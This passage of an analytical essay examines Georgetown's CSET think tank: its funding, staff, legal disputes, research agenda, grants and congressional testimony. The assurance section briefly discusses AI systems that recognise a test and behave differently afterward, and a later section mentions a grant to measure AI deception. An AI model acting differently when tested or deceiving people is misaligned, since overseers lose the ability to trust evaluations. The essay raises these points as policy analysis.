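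Much of this is consistent because Georgetown offered one kind of help and Puglisi wanted another. Georgetown offered its own lawyers, and Murdick's offer was for litigation. Puglisi wanted the university to pay for her defense, and she already had threatening letters to answer. A university's lawyers have to consider the university's interests, which can differ from an author's. Suppose BGI had offered to drop the matter if CSET added a correction to the report. Georgetown might have seen that as a cheap way to end the dispute, while Puglisi might have seen it as a false admission that she was wrong. An author in that position has good reason to want a separate lawyer, though it is also reasonable for a university not to promise to pay whatever that lawyer charges.

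Puglisi believed that Georgetown already owed her indemnity, and told Khanna that honoring the indemnity clause would be a good start. Murdick said it was false to suggest that she had not been offered a defense. Without the clause and the correspondence, an outsider can't tell who was right about what Georgetown had promised.

Puglisi also complained about CSET itself, testifying that the report had met "scathing opposition" inside the center, although it had five peer reviewers and had passed a fact check. Colleagues had told her she was inflexible and that some of her points were a "dog-whistle," a coded appeal to prejudice. They also asked her to cut a passage on the weaknesses of the Western financial data that other CSET researchers used on Chinese companies. She found it curious that the internal comments resembled the arguments of BGI's lawyers.

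The resemblance is weaker evidence than it sounds. The report's main claim was that these companies were close to the Chinese state, so a skeptical colleague and a hostile lawyer would both probably challenge that first. Murdick defended hard reviews as essential for this kind of work. CSET published the report despite the objections and did not withdraw it when the letters came. McCabe and Mickle (2025) reported in the New York Times article *Chinese Companies Use Legal Threats to Halt Foreign Research* that Murdick said a careful review had found nothing to contradict the report. BGI, which maintains that it is a private company and that the report is full of mistakes, had not sued her by then.

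Other cases suggest what the imaginary institute would have faced. When the carmaker BYD sued Scott Paul, the head of an American manufacturing group, he spent years in court and his insurer canceled his policy. At the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that also studies Chinese companies, annual legal costs on such matters rose from nothing in 2018 to 219,000 Australian dollars, McCabe and Mickle found. That was nearly 2% of the think tank's budget, an expense that a center as rich as CSET could have afforded. Universities can face such suits too. A British judge allowed a Chinese clothing company's defamation case against Sheffield Hallam University to go ahead. Georgetown's protection was worth having, but the university had its own view of how much risk to take.

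The dispute also bears on CSET's public identity. Puglisi thought the center was too soft on China, and she blamed Georgetown and what she saw as academics' naive worldview. Her written testimony does not mention Open Philanthropy or effective altruism. It was Georgetown, whose reputation had helped CSET, that had to answer to Congress. The damage does not seem to have lasted, at least with Moolenaar, who gave the keynote at CSET's conference the next year.

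## Government veterans and effective altruists on the staff

Puglisi was one of many former officials on CSET's staff. Georgetown's name might persuade an official to open a report, but an official who called with a question would speak to CSET's staff, several of whom had held similar jobs. A smaller number came from the funder's effective-altruist circles, and CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had both backgrounds.

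### The founding team

Open Philanthropy named eight members of the founding team when it explained its first grant to CSET. The table groups them by the career experience most relevant to a security think tank.

| Founding member | Post at CSET | Earlier work | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Director | Head of the intelligence community's research agency, IARPA | Intelligence |
| William Hannas | Lead analyst | CIA specialist on Chinese science and technology | Intelligence |
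| Michael Sulmeyer | Senior fellow | Cyber planning at the Pentagon, then Harvard | Defense |
| Dewey Murdick | Director of data science | Deputy chief scientist at Homeland Security; IARPA; a private philanthropy | Homeland security |
| Jamie Baker | Distinguished fellow | Chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces, then Syracuse University | The courts |
| Ben Buchanan | Faculty fellow | Georgetown professor working on cybersecurity and statecraft | Academia |
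| Tessa Baker | Director of operations | Business research; consulting for federal agencies | Consulting |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy and plans | Open Philanthropy, then research in Beijing | The funder |

Five of the eight had held government posts, and Tessa Baker had consulted for several agencies. Only Toner came from the funder. These groupings are approximate. Murdick came to CSET from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which, like CSET's funder, is backed by a Facebook fortune. If the eight were grouped by most recent employer, universities would be the largest group, with three.

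Open Philanthropy also chose whom to name. It was explaining its largest grant to date, so it had good reason to pick people with impressive records, and it only linked to the biographies of other founders. LittleSis' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Georgetown University*, an entry in a database of ties among powerful people, reproduces part of an early CSET staff page. The excerpt includes another veteran, Lynne Weil, who ran external affairs after a dozen years on Capitol Hill and four in the executive branch. Five in eight is therefore a fair description of the people the foundation wanted readers to notice, but a poor guide to the 30 or so who worked at CSET by that July, among them data scientists and early-career researchers.

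### Matheny's two careers

The table lists Matheny under intelligence, which leaves out half of his working life. He trained in public health and spent six months in India evaluating an HIV-prevention project. He also co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit that supports research on growing meat from animal cells. Then he directed research at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that studied threats to human survival, and in 2007 he published the article *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*.

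Matheny did not join IARPA, which pays outside scientists to develop technology for the intelligence agencies, until 2009. He started as a program manager working on forecasting and rose to director. In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organizations, posted his talk on effective altruism in government. He also sat on a commission on AI and national security that Congress had created by the time CSET opened.

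Matheny's interests in catastrophic risk and national security both look sincere because they predate CSET. He had written about extinction more than a decade before the center existed, and he had spent most of the years in between in the intelligence community. If either interest had first appeared in 2018, when a foundation with $55 million was looking for a director, one might suspect him of adopting it to please the funder or to make the funder's worries more persuasive in Washington.

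Open Philanthropy valued both Jason Matheny's government experience and his ties to effective altruism. On its grant page, it cited his government posts, and it listed his work with New Harvest, his years in global health and his contribution to a World Bank publication on controlling disease in poor countries as signs that he shared its approach to giving. It concluded that he combined these qualities with national-security credentials "to a unique degree."

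The foundation's page mentioned the CSET director's general attention to the risks of new technology, but not the Oxford institute or the extinction article. A congressional aide who read it would have learned that he cared about problems like malaria, but not that he had worked on human extinction. The omission may have been tactful, since CSET's staff reviewed the page before publication, or the foundation may have thought that global health was the clearer example of cost-effective giving.

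The foundation needed a director with both a security career and ties to effective altruism. Someone with no security career would have struggled to get meetings at the Pentagon. A conventional security official would have given the foundation less reason to expect CSET to use those meetings to talk about accidents and arms races. This helps explain why the foundation said it would have to reconsider its support if CSET's director left.

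Jordan Schneider, who has covered China and technology since 2017, theorized in a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, that CSET exists only because of Matheny. He said that the security risks of China's progress in AI were "completely off the radar" for the funders, and that it took someone they trusted to persuade them.

Schneider had spent years trying to make that case himself, so he was in a position to know how people received it. Still, "completely" is too strong. Open Philanthropy was already funding Richard Danzig's work on military technology in 2017, and Toner, then on its staff, recommended a $260,000 grant for it that August. The foundation knew about the security world before it backed Matheny, but it probably lacked someone who could run a large organization there and whom both sides already trusted.

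### What veterans bring

CSET could afford to hire a former CIA analyst with its $55 million, but it could not have trained one in time to be useful. Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the agency's Open Source Enterprise, which works from publicly available foreign material. Jamie Baker had been a judge for 15 years. People with such records also have former colleagues who can vouch for them. The foundation had relied on such references when it checked Matheny, and an undersecretary deciding whether to meet with a six-month-old think tank could do the same.

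Contacts and references get an adviser a meeting, but the adviser also has to know what the official is able to do. Toner complained to Wiblin and Harris about outsiders who arrive in Washington saying that the State Department "should" do something. She said it helps far more to know how a decision gets made and to suggest a specific way it could go differently. Whoever drafts a policy has to work out which offices must sign off on it and what each of them wants. Toner said she noticed a real difference between colleagues who had worked in an agency and those who, like her, had not.

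CSET researchers later studied a case in which the military had got an AI system into regular use. Toner told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that such cases were the exception. Military people talk about "bilingual" leaders, who understand both technology and operations. The study found that the project had also needed a third skill, getting a purchase through the contracting rules and the lawyers. A brilliant machine learning researcher straight out of a doctorate would have only one of the three.

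Security clearances are even harder to get. In 2019 Toner, an Australian who was then applying for a green card, explained that the clearances relevant to her work were open only to US citizens. She expected her nine months in Beijing to count against her even if she became a citizen, because investigators worry about close and continuing contacts with foreign nationals. Partly as a result, she said, many of the officials who worked on China every day had spent little time there.

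CSET did not need clearances for its research, since it works from public material. Its founders hypothesized that research papers, investment records, job postings and résumés held a good deal that the intelligence agencies had overlooked because anyone could read them. It takes someone like Hannas to know what the agencies tend to overlook. Another advantage of unclassified reports, Toner told ChinaTalk, is that officials can send a colleague a link to a CSET paper, whereas they find it hard to share classified work.

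The veterans also brought opinions and habits that the foundation had not chosen. Puglisi thought CSET was too soft on China. Toner told Schneider that some colleagues were happy to build a personal following online, while others, especially those from the intelligence community, would rather be shot than go on Twitter. If such people had little interest in transformative AI, no one had to tell them to leave it out of their reports. Hiring them may have been a strategic decision, but their beliefs and writing were their own and could make CSET differ in substance from its funder.

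### Recruits from the funder's world

Toner came to CSET through effective altruism, which she had first encountered as a student in Melbourne. At Open Philanthropy, she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI. She had been interested for several years in how AI would affect national security, which she found more concrete and tractable than AI policy in general. She was living in Beijing when she heard about the chance to work with Matheny at Georgetown, which she called "such an obvious choice." Soon after joining CSET, she began a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown while helping to run the think tank.

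Toner told Wiblin and Harris that she thought there were many openings for people who cared about good outcomes, understood the technology and could work well in government. They would not need a detailed long-term plan, only a slightly different set of considerations to bring to the discussion. As an example, which she admitted was grandiose, she recalled a passage about the Cuban missile crisis in Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson. Caro described Robert Kennedy as having a large influence on the decisions because he was thinking about the effects on civilians more than the others in the room.

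An effective altruist could find this very attractive, and so could a critic looking for evidence of a plan to put like-minded people in positions of influence. Toner had something modest in mind, though, and it depended on the newcomer learning the job. She advised listeners to study military history and current defense policy, and to "marinate in the national security world" until they understood what its people worried about.

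CSET also recruited among the audience for that advice. Wiblin disclosed at the start of the 2019 episode that 80,000 Hours and CSET shared a donor, and Toner later said that CSET mainly wanted research fellows. Candidates needed a graduate degree and a couple of years of research experience, in security studies or in fields such as economics, law and history. Fellows would develop a project with the center's leaders, spend a few months on it and then begin another.

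Six years later she returned to the program with a new job opening, for a fellow to lead research on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems.

Open Philanthropy also paid for fellowships that placed people with technical knowledge in Washington offices, the best known being the Horizon fellowship. One donor could therefore support the organization that persuaded a graduate to work on AI policy, the fellowship that gave the graduate a first job, and the think tank that offered the next one. This could produce a group of people with similar worries even if everyone involved was honest.

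It is unclear how much advertising jobs to effective altruists shaped CSET's staff, since the jobs also appealed to people who had never heard of the movement. The best evidence is Toner's remark to ChinaTalk in 2025 that most of her team were not "AGI-pilled," slang for being convinced that AI will soon match people's abilities across the board and change everything. She knows the staff well, and she had no obvious reason to play down their interest in the subject when the interviewer was urging her toward it. Effective altruists need not be AGI-pilled, so the remark does not show how many of the staff belong to the movement. But it does suggest that after six years, the advertising had not filled the center with people who shared the funder's main worry about AI.

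### From Matheny to Murdick to Toner

Matheny left in March 2021 for the White House and later became president of the RAND Corporation. His successor, Murdick, had a similar government background, including time at IARPA. On its 2019 page, Open Philanthropy described Matheny as sharing its approach to doing good, but it did not describe Murdick that way. CSET grew under Murdick. In a fifth-anniversary letter to supporters, he wrote that it had gone from two people to more than 60 full-time employees and had produced over 250 reports. When he stepped down in 2025, CSET (2025) credited him with helping to build its reputation in technology and national security.

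During those years, Toner had the closest ties to the funder of anyone near the top of CSET. She set long-term priorities and, according to CSET, ran a multimillion-dollar program of grants for technical research. One grant supported work at Stanford on measuring the reliability of machine learning systems. So CSET was itself a small funder of AI safety work while a career government scientist led it.

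Toner became interim director in September 2025 and permanent director in June 2026. She was the first director who had worked for Open Philanthropy. CSET's press release on the interim appointment left the foundation out of its account of her career, but CSET's biography of her names it in the second sentence.

She has also been open about her background. She told Schneider that she had her "feet in two worlds" and was from the AI safety community, and she told 80,000 Hours that she enjoyed translating between the "weirdo existential risk community" of the Bay Area and the more staid security community of Washington. Neither remark is quite a declaration of membership in effective altruism, though the AI safety and effective altruist communities overlap heavily. A translator is only useful if the two sides think differently, so her description of the job is some evidence that they differ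 in more than wording.

Her appointment seems to be narrowing it. Schneider observed that CSET had never published an "AI will arrive in 2027" forecast and asked whether it was time. Toner answered that CSET was hiring someone for frontier AI and that she hoped to do more in that area. She said CSET would not predict a date, but that it was important to consider whether AI far beyond human ability might come soon enough to matter for policy. This is close to the question she had kept for weekend reading in 2019.

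Toner's stated reason was that the technology had changed. In a CSET interview about her new post, she said that researchers once had to choose between studying fairly simple systems and speculating about advanced ones, but could now often do concrete work on advanced systems that already existed. That is a good reason, but it would have applied to Murdick as well, and the closed-door workshop on automating AI research took place in July 2025, before he left. It is hard to say how much of the new interest in frontier AI is due to Toner.

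In the same interview she said that CSET's mission would stay the same. The priorities she listed were the use of AI in national security, the workforce, and China, with new challenges at the frontier mentioned after them. She also promised to keep something she admired in Murdick, which was that CSET had no house view and let researchers disagree even on hot-button issues. (Puglisi's experience of her colleagues' objections is a reminder that this can be less pleasant than it sounds.)

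Toner does not hold the most alarming views about AI. She expects progress to remain uneven, with systems that are superb at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others, and thinks this would give governments more time to adapt. She told ChinaTalk that a sudden acceleration could still happen but was not her best guess. Someone who did expect a sudden acceleration might run CSET quite differently.

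When Wiblin asked Toner whether she worried about pandering to funders, she named Open Philanthropy and said that CSET worked hard to publish what it thought was true instead of what the foundation might like to see. She added that people "tune you out" if they expect every paper on AI risk to conclude that the danger is very high and calls for severe measures. A director who cared only about keeping an audience, and not about honesty, would have a strategic reason to commission some reassuring papers. Toner seems to care about both, and an outside reader of those papers could not easily tell which had mattered more.

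Matheny's example is another reason not to read too much into a director's biography. His ties to work on human extinction were at least as strong as Toner's, yet CSET was studying visa procedures when he was director. If anything, Toner's appointment restores a connection to that work that was missing at the top under Murdick. Unlike Matheny, she has not had a government career, and her reputation outside Washington rests largely on her time on OpenAI's board. She told 80,000 Hours that in Washington she still meets people who know CSET's work on security but don't know her name, which suggests that the center's identity no longer depends much on who runs it.

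### The present directors and advisers

The people around her have mostly come from government and universities. CSET's *Our Team* still lists three of the eight founding members named in 2019: Toner, Hannas, who is lead analyst, and Sulmeyer, who is a Georgetown affiliate. Two current researchers hold fellowships named after Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's internal strategy office for four decades. Catherine Aiken, the director of data science and research, came from the University of Maryland as a survey specialist.

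The director of analysis, Cara LaPointe, led strategic assessment for the Department of the Navy. Before that, according to CSET's *Cara LaPointe*, she co-directed a Johns Hopkins institute for making autonomous systems safe, secure and ethical. Given her background, not every CSET project on AI safety should be credited to the center's funder.

CSET announced the founding members of an advisory board in October 2025, the month after Toner took over. CSET lists six people. Four held senior posts in departments concerned with security:

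- Michael Brown ran the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military.
- Alan Estevez spent 36 years at the Defense Department and then oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department.
- Joel Meyer was a deputy assistant secretary at Homeland Security.
- Sarah Sewall held senior roles at the State and Defense Departments.

The other two are Lauren Bedula, who leads the national-security technology practice at a consulting firm, and Michael Howard, chief operating officer of Maryland's public pension system. None of the six biographies mentions Open Philanthropy or an effective-altruist organization.

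CSET's leaders may have chosen a board like this because they thought of CSET as a security think tank and wanted advice from people who knew the field. A new director with a past at Open Philanthropy might also have chosen it to reassure Washington. The biographies don't show which explanation is right, and they are so short that they may leave things out, as the foundation's account of Matheny did. Meyer's biography also points to a potential conflict of interest unrelated to CSET's main donor. He now sells to federal civilian agencies for Anthropic, one of the AI companies whose products and policies CSET's researchers are supposed to assess.

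## Research questions and language chosen for officials of both parties

Former officials could tell CSET what people in their old offices worried about, but CSET still had to turn those worries into questions a researcher could answer in a few months. Its choice of questions and wording probably did as much as its hiring to make it look like a security think tank.

### From a request to a report

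The founders first had to choose a technology, and they considered quantum computing, hypersonic weapons and biotechnology as well as AI. Toner told Wiblin and Harris that they asked whether officials wanted to hear more about each one and whether it was likely to have large effects within a few years. They left biotechnology alone at first because they thought a center at Johns Hopkins was already covering it well. Toner allowed that AI might "do a bit of a blockchain" and stop mattering, in which case CSET would move on. The remark suggests she was not certain that AI was about to transform the world, though it would also have appealed to officials who were tired of hype.

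Most of CSET's AI research topics came from conversations with officials. The researchers then decided how to frame each topic and which exact question would be most useful. Briefings on a finished report could lead to the next request. By its own count, CSET gave its 200th briefing in May 2020, sixteen months after it opened.

CSET's work on AI talent went through all these steps. Many people in Washington wanted to know how the United States compared with China in AI expertise and how it could do better. Neither answer could simply be looked up, so CSET's staff broke the problem into smaller questions about where AI students and researchers were, how they moved between countries, and what paths led from a student visa to permanent residence.

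Some of the answers were encouraging for the United States. Toner's 2019 testimony to the US-China commission included a chart of where patent-holding inventors moved, which showed a net gain of about 190,000 for the United States and a net loss of about 50,000 for China. She had no such chart for AI researchers but expected one to look similar. CSET later found that more than 90% of international students who earned AI-related doctorates in the United States were still there a year after graduating, and more than 80% were still there after five years. Because most stayed, it made more sense for officials to ask what might drive them away than to ask why American universities were training China's workforce.

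*Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector* (Arnold, Heston and colleagues, 2019), one of CSET's first reports, addressed that question using agency data and background conversations with people in AI and immigration. According to CSET's summary, immigration policy was making the American AI sector less able to compete for talent. Most of the problems were years or decades old, but recent changes had made them worse. The law also favored large companies and made it hard for foreign workers to change jobs, which hurt startups.

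A later CSET summary described the obstacles in more detail. It cited an estimate that an Indian with an AI doctorate would wait around 50 years for an employer-sponsored green card. Each year, tens of thousands of graduates from AI-related programs relied on Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign students work in the United States after their degrees, but the program faced legal and political challenges. Graduates who wanted to start a company had no suitable visa.

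The recommendations suited different readers. Arnold and colleagues wanted new immigration pathways for AI students, workers and entrepreneurs, most of which only Congress could create. They also wanted agencies to fix rules and procedures that made recruitment harder. Toner had said that the report would suggest changes to the H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, and to spending by the organizations that screen applicants. An agency lawyer could start on such changes without a vote in Congress. For officials worried about spies, Arnold and colleagues also called for a review of the measures against illicit technology transfer.

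CSET's researchers argued mainly from competitiveness. A Republican who wanted less immigration overall could still want more machine learning researchers, and a Democrat who wanted more immigration could use the same report without mentioning China. A security framing is useful in practice because it gives people who disagree about a subject a reason to agree on one part of it.

CSET kept working on immigration. In May 2023, a national advisory committee on AI highlighted CSET's immigration recommendations. That September, Murdick told senators that Congress could help right away with a targeted program for highly skilled immigrants (*Written testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick*, 2023). Two years later, CSET's workforce team answered the Trump administration's request for information on the same issue, according to the center's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

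The effect of this research is harder to determine. CSET wrote in early 2022 that its talent research had seen "significant uptake" by both the Trump and Biden administrations, but its example was a White House report that cited its work on semiconductor workers. The citation shows that officials read the research, but not that visas were issued any sooner. Tina Huang, who co-wrote the 2019 report with three others, later worked in a congressional office through a CSET fellowship and said she had seen legislation emerge from her work.

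The immigration work also doesn't quite match Open Philanthropy's concerns. More AI researchers in the United States would tend to speed up American AI, and the funder wasn't sure that would do any good. A center trying to reduce the risk that most concerned its funder as quickly as possible would probably have started with something else, unless it wanted to earn officials' trust first.

CSET also studied subjects that officials had not asked about. In 2019 there was very little research on why advanced computer chips mattered for national security, but CSET made them a priority. Its researchers found that China depended on the United States and its allies for the machines that make the chips, so export controls would work only if several countries imposed them together. CSET credited its success partly to having the freedom and money to study a subject for years before it became fashionable.

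The 2025 workshop on automating AI research shows more clearly that demand from officials can't fully explain CSET's agenda. CSET described the subject as increasingly central among AI insiders but "largely absent from policy conversations." So it was now bringing officials a subject that few of them had asked about and that was close to its funder's concerns. It had every right to do this, and its funding policy allows it. The workshop's participants disagreed strongly, and the organizers tried to establish where they agreed and what data would settle their disagreements.

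Donors can also influence the research indirectly. According to CSET's job notice of September 2026, the person who leads its research on national-security uses of AI sets the team's priorities and helps write proposals and reports to funders. A researcher who does both will notice which ideas funders like, even if no funder asks for one.

### Accidents and extinction in seven texts

Comparing Open Philanthropy's explanation of the founding grant with six texts by CSET or its director gives a rough idea of how CSET's vocabulary differed from its funder's. For the immigration report, the comparison covers the main findings and recommendations, and for the 2026 report on military software, it covers the opening summary.

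| Text | Accidents | Reliability | Catastrophe or extinction | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's case for the grant, 2019 | Yes | No | No | Accidents, arms races and first strikes |
| CSET's mission statement, 2019 | No | No | No | Security effects of new technology |
| Immigration report by Arnold and colleagues, 2019 | No | No | No | Loss of AI talent |
| CSET's description of its research on AI accidents, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Systems that fail in ways people don't understand |
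| Murdick's Senate testimony, 2023 | No | No | No | Misuse of AI and poor information about harms |
| CSET's mission statement, 2026 | No | No | No | Security effects of new technology |
| CSET's report on military software, 2026 | No | No | No | Delay in getting software to troops |

None of the seven texts, including the funder's own, mentions catastrophe or extinction. Open Philanthropy's website lists its AI grants under "Global Catastrophic Risks," but its case for this grant doesn't use the phrase. CSET therefore had no mention of extinction to remove from the public case for its existence. The decision to explain the grant in security terms, whoever made it, came before CSET had published anything.

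The two organizations differed more in emphasis. Open Philanthropy's explanation centered on danger, while CSET's mission statements name none. In 2019 CSET said it would study "security impacts" and prepare people to deal with "challenges and opportunities." By 2026 it said it informed "high-stakes decisions," which is a little more urgent but still doesn't say what might go wrong. This difference doesn't show much, because mission statements are only a sentence or two long and organizations usually write them to avoid frightening anyone. There was no reason for the immigration paper to mention accidents either.

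CSET also wrote about AI failures. Its 2023 description of the research on AI accidents opens by calling machine learning systems "failure-prone, unreliable, and opaque." That July, Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase of CSET published a framework for defining and classifying harms from AI, so that regulators could learn from real cases. The center's concern with safety was public, but it was about systems that people were already using.

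Murdick's testimony is the most informative of the seven, because a Senate hearing on threats from advanced technology would have been a natural place to raise the funder's fears. He advised the senators to ask whether the technology behind any warning existed or soon would, whether the government had the tools to respond, and whether those tools could adapt. AI that helped terrorists plan attacks or criminals write phishing messages largely met the first test. Threats from superintelligent AI were "more nebulous," he said, often because people did not yet understand what the technology could do.

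He also thought that press coverage of chatbots helping people start pandemics might be exaggerated, because anyone determined to do harm could already find protocols and laboratory tutorials online. He thought it would do more good to require companies that sell custom DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Such screening was then voluntary. A person who feared a pandemic that killed most of humanity could support that rule too, because it would stop a dangerous order whether the customer had learned the method from a chatbot or a textbook.

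Murdick told senators that superintelligence was nebulous and that a much-discussed biological threat was probably overstated. A director trying to prepare them for his funder's main worry would be unlikely to say that. His testimony looks more like real disagreement about what mattered most in 2023, though he added that a low priority could jump to the top of the list within a month. Another of his judgments looks worse in hindsight. He thought advances in large language models were less relevant to competition with China than they seemed, because a government that censors so much would not make unpredictable chatbots a priority, but by 2025 his colleagues were explaining the Chinese company DeepSeek's models to Congress.

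### Loss of control as a problem of assurance

Open Philanthropy's staff worry that people could lose control of advanced AI systems. CSET's 2023 *Call for research ideas* expresses a closely related worry in terms an engineer or procurement officer would use. It invites research on "assurance," which roughly means producing evidence that a machine learning system is "sufficiently safe for its intended use."

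Engineers have long had ways to produce such evidence. They can examine ordinary software, which a programmer wrote in a known structure, or test a machine in the conditions where it will work. The makers of an automatic brake can list the roads, speeds and weather it has to handle, but nobody can make such a list for a chatbot that people use for tasks as different as tutoring and programming. CSET wanted to know whether anyone could close this gap, and how soon.

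This wording keeps most of the technical problem. People who fear losing control of AI also ask how anyone could know that a very general system will behave well in untested situations. The call invited applicants to look 10 or 20 years ahead, much further than is usual in Washington. It also allowed for the discouraging answer that nobody should use such systems in critical settings for the foreseeable future.

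Officials can also act on the language of assurance. A procurement officer can refuse to buy a system without evidence that it is safe, but can't usefully write a contract requirement to prevent human extinction.

The word "assurance" doesn't convey the scale of the worry, though. A tutoring program that gives wrong answers and an AI system that escapes all human control are both failures of assurance, even though the second would be incomparably worse. "Intended use" also implies that somebody should build the system and has a use for it.

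The definition of assurance is broad enough to include AI that can recognize a test and behave differently once it is over, but a reader who has never heard of this problem would be unlikely to think of it. This loss is subtler, but it concerns what people who worry about loss of control fear most. Suppose an army tests an AI system for planning supply convoys and finds that it chooses a bad route in 3 cases out of 10,000. That is good evidence about ordinary mistakes, but much weaker evidence about how a system that can recognize a test would behave afterward.

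A post on the effective altruism movement's forum, *Less than USD750k grants for general purpose AI assurance*, translated the wording back into the movement's terms, calling the grants "AI Safety / AI Assurance research grants." On LessWrong, another forum where people discuss risks from AI, a reader of the same announcement wondered who was ultimately paying. CSET doesn't name a donor for the program, though Open Philanthropy was by far the center's largest donor. The reader's question is only one comment, but it suggests that even some people close to Open Philanthropy's world did not connect CSET with the funder.

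CSET's China specialists treated another of the funder's subjects, artificial general intelligence (AGI), as a matter of competition with China. AGI means AI as capable as people across the board. In 2023 Huey-Meei Chang briefed senators on China's efforts to build it. By 2025 she and William Hannas, the former CIA analyst, were arguing that China was pursuing several routes to AGI while Americans paid attention only to large language models. They still treated AGI as possible and worth planning for, but the danger they emphasized was that China might get there first, whereas many people in the funder's circles think AGI would be dangerous whoever built it. The emphasis on China also gives officials a reason to hurry, which is why some critics say that security framing fuels a race.

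### Foundational Research Grants

CSET's own staff do most of its research, but Toner's grant program pays outside technical teams. According to CSET's *Foundational Research Grants*, the program supports work on basic technical questions that may affect national security over the long term. Security think tanks rarely fund computer scientists to study how neural networks fail, and CSET lists the program among its initiatives rather than its research areas.

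In early 2022, Murdick mentioned an interest in assurance "at scale", treaty verification, and ways to stop dangerous technology from spreading. That was months before ChatGPT's release made general-purpose AI a popular subject in Washington, so the center was not simply following officials' interests.

The 2023 call offered up to $750,000 per project, to be spent over six months to two years. Applicants did not have to believe that AI was dangerous. They could argue that the gap between testing small systems and testing large ones would last, that engineers would soon close it, or that it didn't exist. CSET was less likely to support a team that only wanted to raise its score on an existing safety test, because a better score would not help officials know what to expect from future systems.

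CSET's 2024 *Call for Research Ideas* offered the same maximum funding for work on how companies should release their most advanced models. Public debate had mostly been about whether to let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. CSET sought options between publishing everything and publishing nothing, better ways to estimate risks before a release, and ways to detect misuse afterward. It praised the companies for working on these questions but noted that they did much of the work in private, so outsiders could not judge the results.

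Some of the nine grants CSET lists would have suited almost any technology funder. The Python Software Foundation improved the reporting of security problems in the public library where programmers download Python code. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy tools, supported a project of the Christchurch Call, an international effort against terrorist content online. Tim Rudner at New York University worked on measuring uncertainty in language models, which matters because their wrong answers often sound confident.

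Several grants dealt with oversight of AI companies. Percy Liang and Daniel Ho at Stanford studied how much access an auditor needs to examine an advanced model properly. Peter Henderson at Princeton compared the safety of different ways of releasing models, and the Partnership on AI developed a framework for monitoring AI agents once people are using them.

Two other projects were much closer to the foundation's fears. The Center for AI Safety, which in 2023 organized a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, received a grant to measure and reduce deception by AI systems. At Berkeley, Jessica Newman and two colleagues worked on defining the point at which risks from frontier AI become intolerable. CSET's latest call for proposals covers internal deployment, when a company uses its most advanced models for its own work, perhaps before anyone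 outside knows they exist.

In the fall of 2023, CSET was choosing research to fund on the future of general-purpose AI, just after its director had told senators that superintelligence was a nebulous threat. CSET did both in public. It has no house view, so its director can doubt that a danger is urgent while a colleague wants somebody to study it, though a suspicious reader could conclude that the center told Congress one thing and funded another. The funder shared its interest in the subject with another CSET donor, the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers.

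### Military software and the Chinese army

Most of CSET's recent work is more conventional. Its researchers on AI and national security study how the United States, its allies and its competitors can use AI effectively. They have looked at AI in military planning, the armed forces' reliance on commercial companies in space, and how people and AI systems should share judgment and control. Only the last topic is plainly close to the funder's worries, and any competent military would also want to study it.

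In the August 2026 report *Outpaced*, Katherine Carroll examined the Authorization to Operate, the formal approval that software needs before a federal agency can use it. CSET presented this requirement as a major barrier between American technology and the "warfighters" who need it. Earlier researchers had described delays in particular branches of the military. Carroll also examined the laws behind the process and the competing incentives of the people who run it, to explain why more than a decade of reform had not fixed it. She quoted a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because repairs to known faults were still waiting for approval.

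In 2019, Open Philanthropy worried that governments would adopt AI too eagerly and cause accidents, whereas Carroll worries that good software arrives too late. These concerns are compatible when the software fixes a dangerous fault, since slow approval leaves the fault in place. They conflict when the software is a new, poorly tested AI system, because delaying approval may prevent an accident. Carroll wants approvals to be secure as well as fast. Still, her summary begins with America's lead in software and AI and the need to get that technology to the military, which is close to the preoccupation with superiority that the foundation had criticized, following *Technology Roulette*.

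The report appears to be by someone who thinks that slow software gets people killed and who would presumably have written it whatever the foundation believed about transformative AI. That makes it hard to see the report as the funder's message in disguise.

After its 2025 report on who was selling AI to the People's Liberation Army, CSET began a series in 2026 on what the army was trying to buy. It hopes to use contracting records to predict what China will do, and says the 2025 report informed congressional oversight of chip exports to China. Other CSET staff explained the first reported hacking campaign in which AI directed much of the work, and briefed a national commission on biotechnology and security.

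### Serving both parties

CSET calls itself nonpartisan, and its *Our Research* still promised "nonpartisan analysis to the policy community" in 2026. Some of the best evidence for the claim is that its witnesses have testified under the leadership of both parties.

| Date | Witness | Body | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Helen Toner | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Members from both parties |
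| February 2023 | Dahlia Peterson and Anna Puglisi | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Members from both parties |
| June 2023 | Dewey Murdick | House Science Committee | Republican |
| July 2023 | Jenny Jun | House Foreign Affairs subcommittee | Republican |
| September 2023 | Anna Puglisi | Senate Energy Committee | Democratic |
| September 2023 | Dewey Murdick | Senate Homeland Security subcommittee | Democratic |
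| October 2023 | William Hannas | House Judiciary subcommittee | Republican |
| May 2025 | Helen Toner | House Judiciary subcommittee | Republican |
| July 2025 | William Hannas | Senate Small Business Committee | Republican |

By early 2022, CSET's experts had received a dozen invitations to testify, including from the House Budget Committee and both chambers' intelligence committees. Democrats controlled the House throughout that period and took the Senate from Republicans partway through it.

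The table can't show which party chose each witness, because the minority often picks one of the witnesses at a hearing. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) records that Democrat Maggie Hassan chaired the Senate hearing where Murdick appeared, and that Republican Mitt Romney was the senior minority member. Murdick addressed both of them, and none of his recommendations was obviously partisan.

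The size of CSET's staff also helps it reach both parties. Republican-led committees heard from CSET on Chinese espionage, trade secrets and North Korean hackers, which are subjects suited to someone like Hannas, while Murdick could discuss tracking harms from AI. A smaller group with one message would have depended on both parties being interested in that message.

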